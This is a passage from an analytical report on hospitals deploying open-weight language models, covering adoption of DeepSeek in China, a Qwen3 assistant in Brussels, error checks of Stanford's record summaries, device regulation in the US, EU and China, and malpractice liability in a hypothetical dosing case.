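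Speed would also matter. Penda chose GPT-4o over models that reason first because the advice has to arrive before the officer explains the plan to the patient. In earlier versions, it arrived when the patient was leaving for the pharmacy or laboratory, and officers found it awkward to take back what they had said. When open-weight models answer without reasoning, they fall further behind proprietary ones on questions from clinical work. A hospital with slow hardware might therefore have to accept weaker advice to get it in time.

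Findings about clinicians probably carry over to open-source models better than findings about the model tested. Clinical officers in Nairobi acted on only part of the advice, and physicians in Haifa used their system less each week. Neither problem depends on whether the model is open-source. The 4.2% rate of unsafe or inappropriate red alerts applies only to GPT-4o with Penda's instructions and patients.

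The effect on patients could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Penda already had regular audits and an older system of automatic reminders, and adherence to guidelines had risen from 40% to over 90% after these were introduced. Clinics without them might have more errors to prevent, while hospitals staffed by specialists might have fewer. Richard Riley, another of the trial's researchers, says the findings still need testing in richer countries.

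The patients would differ even more. Only 136 of the 9,347 patients in the Kenyan analysis were over 55, and the trial excluded anyone who needed emergency stabilisation or immediate referral. Many hospital patients are old, seriously ill and on several medicines, so both preventing an error and giving bad advice can affect them more. In the NHS, gpt-oss-120b's medication reviews were worst for the patients who took the most medicines.

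## What is known from hospitals already using open-weight models

Hospitals installed open-weight models without waiting for trials. Hundreds in China adopted DeepSeek within months of its release, and a university hospital in Brussels gave more than a thousand staff an assistant based on Qwen. These hospitals have reported how often clinicians use the systems and for what, but little about how often the answers are right.

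### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

The Third Affiliated Hospital of Sun Yat-sen University was the first of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals to announce that it was using DeepSeek, on 10 February 2025, three weeks after the release of DeepSeek-R1. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* that 33 of the 100 had it by 10 March.

*Medical damage liability risk of medical AI* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) gives the best national count, reporting that over 830 hospitals were running DeepSeek on their own systems by June 2025. Of these, 445 were tertiary hospitals, the highest grade in China, and 128 were of unknown grade. The count is eighteen months old and relies on hospitals' own published news, so it misses any hospital that installed the model without announcing it and includes any that announced it but hardly used it.

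Reports from 2026 describe further growth in medical AI generally but do not update the DeepSeek count. Peking Union Medical College Hospital has supplied its rare-disease assistant to 419 hospitals, according to 太原新闻网's *哪些“AI医生”已上岗？* (2026). China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026) describes more hospitals developing their own language models.

Jiang and colleagues searched the websites and WeChat accounts of the top 100 hospitals up to late June 2025 and found 58 DeepSeek deployments in 48 of them. They also collected 27 studies that had tested DeepSeek on clinical cases, and compared the hospitals' announcements with the studies' findings.

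| | 58 announced deployments | 27 published studies |
|---|---|---|
| Help with diagnosis | 60% | 30% |
| Recommend treatment | 40% | 26% |
| Write clinical documents | 50% | None |
| Accuracy of diagnosis | 90% to 100% | 62% to 93% |
| Accuracy of treatment advice | 85% to 95% | 64% to 87% |
| Mention unsuitable recommendations as a risk | 2% | 48% |

Of the 58 announcements, 21 (36%) mentioned an assessment before deployment, and 13 (22%) gave results. No announcement explained how the hospital had tested the model or which cases it had used. None of the 27 studies tested a system that a hospital had installed. Half of the deployments were meant to help write clinical documents, a task that none of the studies had examined.

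Good results in an announcement are weak evidence if the announcement omits the number of cases. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and 58 hospitals each test it on 20 cases. About 12 of them would measure an accuracy of 90% or more by chance. If only those 12 published their results, readers would overestimate the model's accuracy. The published studies were also small, with a median of 21 cases, and most used simulated patients, but readers can see these limits.

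Some hospitals may have done tests they never announced. Jiang and colleagues think most had too little time for a comprehensive assessment, and the dates are consistent with this. A hospital that announced R1 by 10 March had used it for seven weeks at most, which is enough time to run exam questions and try the model on old records, but hardly enough to study how physicians use it.

More than half of the announcements also left out the model version. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* (2026) lists Peking Union and Peking University First Hospital among the hospitals that run the full R1. Others may run a distilled version, the kind that did worst in two of the stress tests. Hospitals that announce they use "DeepSeek" may therefore be running models of very different quality.

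### Too fast, or overdue

In April 2025, four researchers, including the ophthalmologist Tien Yin Wong of Tsinghua University, warned in *JAMA* that hospitals might be adopting DeepSeek "too fast, too soon". Shen summarises their argument in *DeepSeek's AI in hospitals is 'too fast, too soon'*. DeepSeek produces plausible but false statements, and physicians who trust it too readily may make wrong diagnoses. More cautious physicians have to check the output, which takes time they may not have in an emergency. Many hospitals also lack the defences to protect a model they run themselves.

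Wong told The Wire China that the greatest danger was a loss of trust, and that if misdiagnoses led to tragic accidents, the use of AI in health care could be set back by years, perhaps a decade. Jiang and colleagues write that hospitals felt pressure to install DeepSeek quickly to avoid looking backward, which gave them a reason to publicise successes and keep quiet about problems.

In the expert consensus *医疗机构部署DeepSeek专家共识*, 曹, 王 and colleagues (2025) asked hospitals to assess their needs, data and legal risks before installing DeepSeek and to monitor it afterwards. The consensus came out on 29 March 2025, after hundreds of hospitals had installed the model.

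The case for adoption is strongest where doctors are scarce. Rural China has far fewer physicians per person than the national average. Family doctors in both rural and urban areas also register residents, follow up chronic diseases and keep public health records, often with too few staff, according to Xinhua's *AI drives digital transformation in China's primary care* (2026). Waiting for better evidence harms their patients if the model would have improved their care.

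How much the model helps depends on who uses it. Suppose, for illustration, that it gives the right diagnosis in 80 of 100 cases.

- A village doctor is right in 55 of the cases. The model alone is right in 30 and the doctor alone in 5. If the doctor always follows the model, 25 more patients get the right diagnosis.
- A specialist is right in 90. The model alone is right in 4 and the specialist alone in 14. If the specialist follows the model in half of these disagreements, 2 patients gain and 7 lose.

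A village doctor who cannot judge the model's advice can still gain a great deal from it, but only if the model is much better than the doctor in a village clinic, where notes are brief and tests are few, and its mistakes are no more dangerous than the doctor's. No published study of DeepSeek has established either condition.

China Daily's *Digitized medical services scale up, but real-world performance remains uneven* (2026) quotes Wu You of Tsinghua University as saying that large tertiary hospitals usually try AI systems first and that primary care seldom adopts them directly. One reason is that a physician is supposed to be able to correct the output, and small clinics find that harder to guarantee. In Wu's study of AI for lung scans at two Beijing hospitals, less experienced doctors relied more on the software's suggestions, and for a while some of them produced more false positives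 and took longer over their reports. That software was not a language model, but junior doctors also had trouble in the anaesthesia experiment with DeepSeek-R1, where they missed most of the planted errors.

Starting with large hospitals makes sense if they test the model and share what they learn. But none of the top hospitals' announcements described their methods, so smaller hospitals have learned little from them.

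Software can also do some of the checking. Peking University First Hospital built an assistant for chronic kidney disease in which a language model gives individual advice, while a separate program with fixed rules warns of critical test values and blocks unsuitable prescriptions. These rules work equally well whether or not the local doctor is an expert, but they catch only errors that someone anticipated.

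### What clinicians report

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) surveyed 571 medical professionals from 102 Chinese institutions for *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare*. Of the respondents, 43.3% said their institution had deployed DeepSeek. The figure was 47.6% in eastern China and 23.1% in the west, where doctors are generally scarcer. Many clinicians in hospitals with DeepSeek do not use it for their notes.

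Only 112 respondents (19.6%) had ever used DeepSeek for clinical documentation. About 247 worked in an institution with DeepSeek, so at most 45% of those with access had used it for this purpose, though some may have used it for other tasks. Of all respondents, 52.5% reported ethical concerns and 74.0% saw value in DeepSeek for training residents. The researchers recruited online through professional networks, which probably attracted people interested in the subject, so actual use may be lower.

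Other surveys show much higher use, but they cover other tools and tasks. *The “DeepSeek effect” and the adoption–integration gap of generative artificial intelligence* compares two groups of critical care physicians in Chinese tertiary hospitals, one surveyed before DeepSeek's release and one after. Some form of generative AI was in use by 64.7% of the 456 physicians in the first group and 94.1% of the 372 in the second. In each group, only about 13% had any training in generative AI.

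Growth in use is hard to measure from these figures because only 25.5% of the second group said they had used generative AI before January 2025, although 64.7% of the first group had reported using it at the time. Either the two groups differed more than their similar ages and job titles suggest, or many physicians misremembered. The lack of training is the more worrying result, and it does not depend on physicians remembering when they started using AI.

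Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *Adoption, usage patterns, and perceptions of DeepSeek among medical interns* that about a third of 634 interns at a teaching hospital in Anhui used DeepSeek, mainly for assignments, looking things up and translation. Much of the DeepSeek use that physicians and students report may therefore not involve the system their hospital installed. If they use the public app instead, the hospital cannot see what they ask, and patient data may leave its systems.

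### An assistant inside the record in Brussels

The Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, has published a much fuller account. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a chat assistant based on Qwen3-235B. It runs on a $400,000 server with eight GPUs, which the hospital also uses for coding and research. The team estimates that a hospital could run a smaller model for the same purposes on hardware costing less than $50,000.

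A physician opens the assistant from within a patient's electronic record. The system then works as follows.

1. The record system issues a digital pass that lets the assistant read only what this physician may see about this patient.
2. The software collects the patient's age, sex, allergies, chronic conditions, medicines and vaccinations, with the date of each entry.
3. It adds up to 20 signed documents from the hospital, within a limit of 50,000 characters, and can add the ten most recent discharge letters, consultation notes and imaging reports from other providers in Brussels.
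4. If the question calls for medical literature, the model writes a search query for a local copy of selected PubMed articles and picks the three most relevant results.
5. The model writes its answer, and the screen lists the sources with links to the originals.

The physician can switch sources on or off and choose a faster mode without reasoning. All patient data stay on the hospital's network.

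The limits in the third step are a possible source of errors. Patients with long histories have far more than 20 documents, and the model cannot mention what the software did not give it. In the pilot, physicians complained that the assistant lacked pathology results. This happened because the hospital had not indexed the reports correctly, a problem that a test of Qwen3 alone would not have revealed.

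The hospital first ran a one-month pilot with 28 senior physicians from nine specialties. Eighteen of them used the assistant daily and five gave up after trying it. The hospital then opened the system to physicians, nurses and students, and recorded their use from 8 May to 13 October 2025.

| | Pilot | Routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 28 | 1,028 |
| Conversations | 482 | 14,910 |
| Finding information | 29.2% | 36.8% |
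| Summarising | 29.5% | 26.5% |
| Writing notes | 15.1% | 20.7% |
| Diagnosis or other decision support | 25.1% | 11.0% |
| Positive ratings, as a share of answers | 25 (3.1%) | 90 (0.4%) |
| Negative ratings, as a share of answers | 22 (2.7%) | 100 (0.5%) |

Staff mostly used the assistant to find information and draft text, the tasks at which open-weight models have done best in tests on real records. But 1,643 of the 14,910 conversations (11.0%), or about ten a day, were requests for decision support. The true number may be higher because Qwen3 itself classified the conversations, using only the first message and an automatic title. A conversation that began with a laboratory result and ended with treatment advice was therefore counted as finding information.

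Many people used the assistant, but not often. Griot and colleagues report a median of one conversation per user per day, but this must cover only the days on which a user opened the assistant, because the whole hospital had about 94 conversations a day and 561 active users. They counted people as active if they used it at least weekly after their first conversation, so someone who first tried it in the final week would also qualify.

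Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that 51.9% of clinicians' queries to OpenEvidence, a proprietary tool for looking up medical evidence, concerned clinical decisions, often outside their own specialty. The share of risky requests evidently depends on what a tool is built for, so the 11.0% in Brussels may not hold for a chatbot that offers medical knowledge without the patient's record.

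### Why falling feedback matters

The Brussels team studied whether such a system was feasible and whether staff would adopt it. The study deliberately left out clinical outcomes and time savings, and nobody systematically checked whether the answers were correct. The hospital logged when people used the assistant, how long answers took and how often the software failed, and it reviewed users' voluntary ratings and comments. Before changing the model, the hospital runs MedQA and some internal tests, then has selected physicians try the new version.

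This leaves the ratings as the main source of information on errors in daily use. Users rated a much smaller share of answers in routine use than in the pilot. Negative ratings fell from 2.7% of answers to 0.5%, and positive ratings fell from 3.1% to 0.4%, so the drop in negative ratings doesn't show that the answers improved.

With so few ratings, very different error rates can produce the same number of reports. Suppose 1% of 20,000 answers contain a dangerous error, and physicians notice half of these 200 errors and report one in 20 of those they notice. The hospital receives five reports. It would also receive five if 5% of the answers were dangerous and physicians still noticed half of the errors but reported only one in 100 of those.

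The ratings are also a poor record of the errors that physicians did notice. At least two of the 25 positive ratings in the pilot came with a comment describing a mistake. In one case, the assistant had misreported which eye muscles a surgeon had operated on. Conversely, in the only answer that a physician labelled a hallucination, the assistant had written that the team was considering palliative care, which was true but did not appear in the record.

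Griot and colleagues conclude that voluntary feedback may not be enough to supervise such a system. They suggest checking samples of conversations and using a second model to detect unsafe answers.

### What Stanford found by checking summaries

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a platform that clinicians at Stanford Medicine already use to ask questions about a patient's entire record. It serves here as a comparison because it is not a purely open-weight system. ChatEHR selects a model according to the length of the record, and its results are for the platform as a whole, not any one model. An older Stanford tool, SecureGPT, offers 18 proprietary and open-weight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek.

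Stanford opened the chat in September 2025 to about 7,000 physicians and other clinicians, who had to watch a training video first. In about three months, 1,075 people used it in over 23,000 sessions, with about 100 people using it on a typical day. As in Brussels, they mostly asked for summaries and for facts from the record.

The team checked a 10% sample of conversations, which contained 719 summaries, for errors. A program split each summary into short passages and searched the patient's record for up to 200 similar passages. The team then used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a proprietary model, to check whether the record supported each clinical fact in the summary. The model classified an unsupported statement as an inaccuracy if it contradicted the record and as a hallucination if nothing in the record corresponded to it.

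The summaries averaged 1.60 inaccuracies and 0.73 hallucinations each, and half had at least two such errors. Most of the errors that the team reviewed by hand during the pilot involved mixing up the order of events, numbers, or who had done what. At this rate, the roughly 7,100 summaries that ChatEHR wrote in those twelve weeks contained about 16,500 unsupported statements. Some were surely trivial, and some may be false alarms, since the search can miss the passage that supports a statement.

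The users' ratings were more favorable, with 72.6% of ratings for summaries of a patient's history being positive. A physician may reasonably like a summary that contains one wrong date if it saved ten minutes of reading, but may also not have noticed the error.

The contrast is even greater with Brussels, where physicians asked for a summary in 142 pilot conversations and reported one hallucination. At Stanford's rate, 142 summaries would contain about 100. The models, records and definitions all differ, so the Brussels assistant may not have made anywhere near that many. Still, the comparison shows that a hospital can learn little about the number of errors by counting complaints.

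Stanford also runs seven automations, which apply a fixed instruction to many records, for example to find patients who might benefit from hospice care. These are easier to monitor because the task never changes. The team tests them on cases whose answers clinicians have agreed on, and repeats the tests whenever the underlying model changes. Performance varied widely between tasks in early pilots. Two-thirds of the summaries for an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, compared with one in eight of the shift summaries for nurses.

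The reported first-year savings of $6 million are uncertain. For the chat, Shah and colleagues estimate savings of about $2.2 million a year by assuming that each query saves ten minutes, which they did not measure. Any time physicians spend checking answers reduces those savings.

### What an absence of incident reports can mean

Wang and Zhou searched China's public database of court judgments and found no case about harm from medical AI software. They also found widely shared news stories about such cases, all of them false. One described a Shanghai patient who nearly died after an "AI doctor" misdiagnosed pneumonia. Another reported that a family had claimed 3 million yuan from a hospital, a developer and a physician, and gave the date and the Beijing court.

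The absence of judgments could mean that DeepSeek has harmed very few patients. Physicians may catch most of its errors, and the survey by Liu and colleagues suggests that many physicians hardly use it. The Kenyan studies also showed that most errors in ordinary care do no lasting harm.

But there would probably be no recorded cases even if patients had been harmed. The harm from a missed diagnosis usually looks like the natural course of the disease. The patient may not know that the physician consulted a model, and the record may not show it. A physician who reports that the model was wrong also admits to having followed it. Privately settled disputes never reach the database, and those that go to court can take years.

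If advice from language models seriously harmed 20 patients in a country in one year, and one such case in 50 ended in a published judgment that mentioned the software, the expected number of these judgments would be 0.4. The chance of finding none would be about two in three.

Searching for errors directly, as the safety study in the Kenyan clinics did, can reveal harmful advice even when no patient has been harmed. Nobody has published a comparable review of DeepSeek's advice in the Chinese hospitals that Jiang and colleagues examined, so the lack of court cases there is almost no evidence of how safe that advice is.

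## When a hospital's own model is a regulated medical device

Whether medical device law applies to a product depends on what the product is for. Software offered for diagnosing or treating patients is a medical device, and its manufacturer has to show that it is safe and works. The developer of a general open-weight model usually claims no medical use for it, so the model as released is not a device and the developer is not a device manufacturer.

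A general language model acquires a medical purpose when a hospital connects it to its records, writes a prompt that asks for possible diagnoses and tells staff what the tool is for. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device and not just the general model inside it, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A company that builds the tool and sells it under its own name is the manufacturer, but a hospital can become the manufacturer if it builds the tool itself.

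In the European Union, a product's intended purpose is what the manufacturer states in the label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation, so Bonn's written rule limiting use to text support in radiology has legal weight. US regulators can also infer intended purpose from the product's design and how it reaches users. A general chat window is harder to classify. In Brussels, some staff asked for decision support from an assistant that was mostly used to find information. A hospital that only tolerates such requests has a stronger case that it is not offering a diagnostic tool than one that adds a "suggest diagnoses" button.

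### Decision support in the United States

In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support from the definition of a medical device. The software must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from sensors such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published guidelines.
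3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

FDA's first full interpretation, issued in 2022, drew complaints that it added requirements Congress had not written, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). FDA replaced it on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version with a minor correction on 29 January.

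The main change concerns software that gives a single answer. FDA classifies software that gives a specific diagnosis or treatment as a device because it regards that output as a directive, not a recommendation. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026) says the agency will not enforce device rules against such software if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The software is still legally a device, and FDA could change this policy without congressional approval.

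A model that interprets a scan is a device, but one that only summarises the radiologist's written report need not be. FDA treats a single blood pressure reading as medical information, but hourly pulse and oxygen readings as a pattern, even if they come from the patient's record. A model that searches an intensive care record for signs of deterioration would be a device because it analyses such patterns. FDA also regulates alarms for life-threatening conditions such as sepsis, because the physician has too little time to review the basis for the alarm. A warning system like Haifa's SHAKED would therefore probably be a device in the United States.

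The software's information should also come from sources that the medical community accepts. FDA would regulate a tool that bases a specific diagnosis on information nobody can trace to such sources. This is a problem for an open-weight model that answers from its parameters, since the hospital seldom knows what was in the training data. Retrieval from current guidelines makes compliance easier, although the model's answers may still include claims that the guidelines don't contain.

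Independent review is the hardest condition for a language model to meet. An official confirmed that a tool based on a language model may qualify if physicians can sufficiently review the basis for its advice, according to the March 2026 briefing transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). FDA recommends telling physicians what data the developer used, how the software performed in validation studies and which inputs were missing for the patient.

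In one of FDA's examples, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and its developer discloses that it was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. FDA still classifies it as a device, partly because physicians cannot tell whether the test data were independent of the training data or which factors influenced a recommendation. A hospital that downloads a general model usually knows even less about how it was trained. FDA accepts other ways of letting physicians review the basis for a recommendation, and citations they can open are an obvious candidate.

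However, the condition concerns what the software is meant to enable, regardless of how physicians use it. The dermatologists who used Llama 4 Scout could read its sources, but the citations often led them to accept wrong answers. The FDA may request usability testing but does not recommend a particular test.

### American hospitals that build their own tools

A hospital whose tool does not meet these conditions may still have little contact with FDA, because the duty to notify the agency before marketing applies to devices in commercial distribution. BioWorld's *US Senate evaluates site-specific use of AI in health care* reports that many facilities use AI tailored to their own patients and avoid FDA regulation because they do not distribute it commercially.

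The legal basis for this is less secure than the practice suggests. Health Law Advisor's *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers* quotes a clause that protects a practitioner's authority to use "any legally marketed device" on a patient. A tool a hospital built for itself has never been marketed, so the clause does not clearly cover it. FDA's registration rules also exempt licensed practitioners who make devices solely for their own practice, but a hospital with thousands of clinicians may not count as a single practice.

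The agency has not settled these questions. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI, which produces new text or images. The paper proposes judging risk by how strongly the software directs an action and by the consequences of a wrong output. Covington points out that the paper does not explain which functions are devices or how much evidence each level of risk requires. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is not guidance and changes no policy. The agency had received more than 500 comments by November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

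FDA also suggested that developers of general models could voluntarily file information about them with the agency for device makers to refer to. Filing would not authorise a model for any medical use, and device makers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness themselves (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Such a file could help a hospital that knows little about how its model was trained, but a developer that gives its weights away and claims no medical use has little reason to prepare one.

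The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices, none of which appears to use generative AI. Most reached the market after their makers showed that they were substantially equivalent to an existing device. A hospital or company seeking authorisation for a generative model would probably find this route difficult, because it would have no authorised generative device to compare the model with.

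### Classification and the in-house exemption in the European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease in individual patients. Software that only stores, transmits or searches records is not a medical device. The regulation has no general exclusion for software that gives advice a physician can review.

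In 2017, under the previous rules, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a program is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The FDA, by contrast, lists notifications of drug interactions among the functions that can be exempt from device regulation, so the same prescription checker can be a device in the EU but not in the US.

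Rule 11 of the regulation sets the risk class of software. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions belongs to class IIa. It belongs to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Most other software belongs to class I. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any device in class IIa or above before it goes on the market.

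Article 5(5) exempts devices that a health institution makes and uses itself from most of the regulation, including this outside assessment. It applies to every risk class, but the device still has to meet the general safety and performance requirements. The main conditions are as follows:

- The hospital does not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
- It makes and uses the device under an appropriate quality management system.
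- It documents why no equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' specific needs, or can do so well enough.
- It publishes a declaration that identifies the device and confirms that it meets the safety requirements, or justifies any exceptions.
- It documents the design, performance and intended purpose, and gives the authorities information on request.
- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects problems.

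Under these conditions, an EU hospital that supplied a diagnostic tool to others, as Peking Union has done with its rare-disease assistant, would lose the exemption as soon as the software reached a separate legal entity. Confidentiality or a lower price alone would not justify building a tool, because the test concerns patients' needs. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the rules for software and for in-house devices, so a hospital should check for amendments before relying on this list.

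### What the EU's AI Act adds

Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A hospital that builds a system for its own use also puts it into service, so it can be both provider and deployer.

The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Providers must manage risks, control data quality, document the system, keep logs, enable human oversight, and test accuracy and security. Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs, and assign competent people to oversee it.

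AI that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk if device law requires a third party to assess it. A commercial diagnostic tool in class IIa needs this assessment, so it is high-risk. An in-house device does not need it, so on a plain reading the high-risk duties do not apply. This matters more than the open-source exemption, which does not cover high-risk systems.

Emergency triage is an exception, because the act lists systems for it as high-risk whether or not a third party has to assess them. A hospital that fine-tuned a small model to assign urgency levels, as in the experiment with American emergency records, could have a provider's duties even if it had met every condition for an in-house device.

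The act normally requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give the companies and institutions that build on it technical information about its abilities and limits. It exempts developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk. A hospital that builds on an exempt model may therefore have to document its own system without documentation of the model.

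The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the act lists separately, including emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* confirms that the later date covers medical devices.

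Labelling rules apply sooner. According to the timetable in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, published by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, providers of text-generating systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to make their output recognisable as artificial. The open-source exemption does not remove this duty. The duty has an exception for tools that only assist with standard editing, which might cover language correction but probably not writing a new discharge summary.

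### Device approval and medical practice in China

China regulates both the product and the way doctors use it. Under 2021 classification principles from its drug and device regulator, medical AI software is a device if its core function is to process data from medical devices, such as scans or heart tracings, for a medical purpose. Software that works from patients' complaints or the written conclusions of test reports is not a device. This test resembles the first American condition, but China does not also require that a physician be able to review the basis for the advice.

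A DeepSeek system that reads only notes and reports can therefore suggest diagnoses without product approval. If it also analyses scans for diagnosis or treatment advice, and its safety and effectiveness are not yet well established, it needs approval from the national regulator as a class III device, the highest class. The 2021 device regulation lets qualified hospitals develop their own diagnostic reagents when none is on the market, but has no equivalent clause for software.

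Rules on medical practice fill part of the gap. Wang and Zhou write that Chinese law lets AI assist with a diagnosis but requires a qualified doctor to make the final one. National rules on internet medicine from 2022 prohibit AI from writing prescriptions automatically and require the doctor who sees the patient to write them. In February 2025, Hunan's medical insurance bureau repeated the ban in a notice about pharmacies.

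Neither text was written for hospital wards, but Wang and Zhou advise hospitals to follow the bans anyway and not to let DeepSeek generate prescriptions automatically. It is unclear how this applies when the model suggests a dose and a doctor writes the prescription. A doctor who copies the suggestion after a glance complies with the wording just as much as one who considers it first.

Jiang and colleagues found that leading hospitals did not disclose how they had tested DeepSeek, and then called for existing regulation to extend to the organisations that adapt and use such models.

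### Three uses compared

The table applies these rules to a model that reads text and advises physicians. The entries are general interpretations, and a change in the instructions or the patients can alter the result.

| Use | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a record | Usually not a device if the physician can check the summary against the record | Probably not a device if it only restates the record for documentation; class IIa or higher if meant to guide treatment | Not a device |
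| Listing possible diagnoses | Not a device if the physician can review the basis and has time to do so | A device, class IIa or higher | Not a device, but a doctor must make the diagnosis |
| Recommending a dose | Not a device if it offers reviewable options based on approved labelling; a device if the decision is urgent | A device, class IIa or higher, depending on the harm a wrong dose could do | Probably not a device, but a doctor must write the prescription |

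The American entry for doses needs qualifying because a tool that gives one dose when several would be reasonable provides a specific treatment output. Such a tool is a device, and FDA's policy of non-enforcement does not cover it. The policy may apply if only one dose is appropriate and the decision can wait. FDA's own dosing example, a calculator for mealtime insulin, is instead a device because patients use it themselves and need the answer immediately.

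Summaries are the least settled case in Europe. A model that summarises 20 documents does more than a simple search because it determines which facts are left out, and the next physician may base treatment on the result. The United Kingdom has taken a stricter view than the table suggests for the United States. In 2025 guidance on software that listens to consultations and drafts notes, NHS England advised that a tool that only transcribes is probably not a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise probably is.

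This is sensible, given the errors that Stanford found in its summaries. Device law in the other systems depends more on whether software gives advice than on how easily a physician can detect its errors.

### Too little scrutiny, or too few suppliers

Critics can argue that these rules let hospitals use most locally built systems without an independent assessment. An American hospital does not distribute its tool commercially, a European one can use the in-house exemption, and a Chinese one can restrict the model to text. Many of the DeepSeek systems in Chinese hospitals may be legal, but their legal status is not evidence that their advice is safe.

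Hospitals also have reasons not to test their own models too rigorously. A team that has spent a year building a tool wants it to succeed, and its hospital decides how to test the tool and whether to publish the results. Vendors have similar incentives, but the vendor of a class IIa device at least has to convince a notified body.

One argument against stricter rules is that they would leave hospitals dependent on a few large vendors. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that regulation throughout a product's life creates barriers to entry and concentrates the market. The concern is reasonable because a vendor can spread the cost of an assessment across its customers. If an outside assessment costs €500,000, a vendor with 200 customers can recover it by charging each of them €2,500, while a hospital that builds its own model pays the whole amount, and perhaps pays again after a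 major change.

A shared product may also suit local patients less well. In Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in FDA Regulation of AI*, Thompson, a regulatory lawyer, says that hospitals' desire for algorithms that are as accurate as possible for their own patients conflicts with FDA's expectation of evidence from more than one site. For language models, the benefit of local development is plausible but rarely measured. Fine-tuning on local documents greatly improved the removal of names and dates in Lausanne, but that is not evidence that a locally built diagnostic tool would outperform a commercial one.

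Cost is a much stronger argument against requiring a full product assessment for every tool than against requiring disclosure. A hospital that has tested its model properly can publish the version, intended use, number of cases and error rates at little extra cost, and other hospitals can learn from them. The FDA has also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device reaches the market if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards. That would lower a hospital's initial cost, but voluntary ratings like those in Brussels would be far too weak as monitoring.

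The EU's in-house exemption comes closest to a compromise, because it requires documentation and a public declaration but no outside assessor. However, nobody outside the hospital has to read the documents unless an authority asks for them. The exemption could also make hospitals dependent on vendors, even though it seems to prevent this. Once a company sells an equivalent device that meets the patients' needs, the hospital can no longer justify its own under the exemption, even if it is cheaper and keeps the data in the hospital.

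## Who is liable when the advice harms a patient

Liability law determines who pays if a tool contributes to an injury, while device law determines what a hospital must do before using the tool. One injury can lead to claims against the physician, the hospital, the company that built the tool and the developer of the model. A hypothetical case shows how these claims differ.

A 78-year-old woman who weighs 70 kilograms has a blood clot in her leg. Her physician asks the hospital's assistant how much enoxaparin, a blood thinner, to give her. A software company, the integrator, built the assistant by connecting an open-weight model to the hospital's records and guideline library, and it runs on the hospital's own computers. The assistant recommends 70 milligrams twice a day and cites a guideline. The cited passage covers the right drug and disease, but it applies to patients with healthy kidneys.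 The patient's kidneys are failing, so she should get 70 milligrams once a day. Her kidney test result is in the record, but the integrator's software did not pass it to the model. The physician opens the citation, sees nothing wrong and prescribes the double dose. Four days later the patient has a brain haemorrhage that leaves her unable to speak.

No court in the United States, the European Union or China is known to have ruled on a case in which a patient was harmed because a physician followed a language model's advice. Predictions about who would be liable therefore rest on general liability rules, older cases about other products, and experiments with mock jurors.

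### The physician

In both the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice has to prove that the physician owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). A physician breaches the duty, and is negligent, by failing to meet the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful practitioner would have done in the same circumstances.

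The patient has a strong argument because physicians know that the dose of this drug depends on kidney function, and the test result was in the record. The physician can reply that careful colleagues would also have trusted a tool that the hospital provided, especially after opening its source. The experiment in which citations led dermatologists to give up correct answers supports this reply, although the fact that other physicians make the same mistake does not necessarily make it reasonable.

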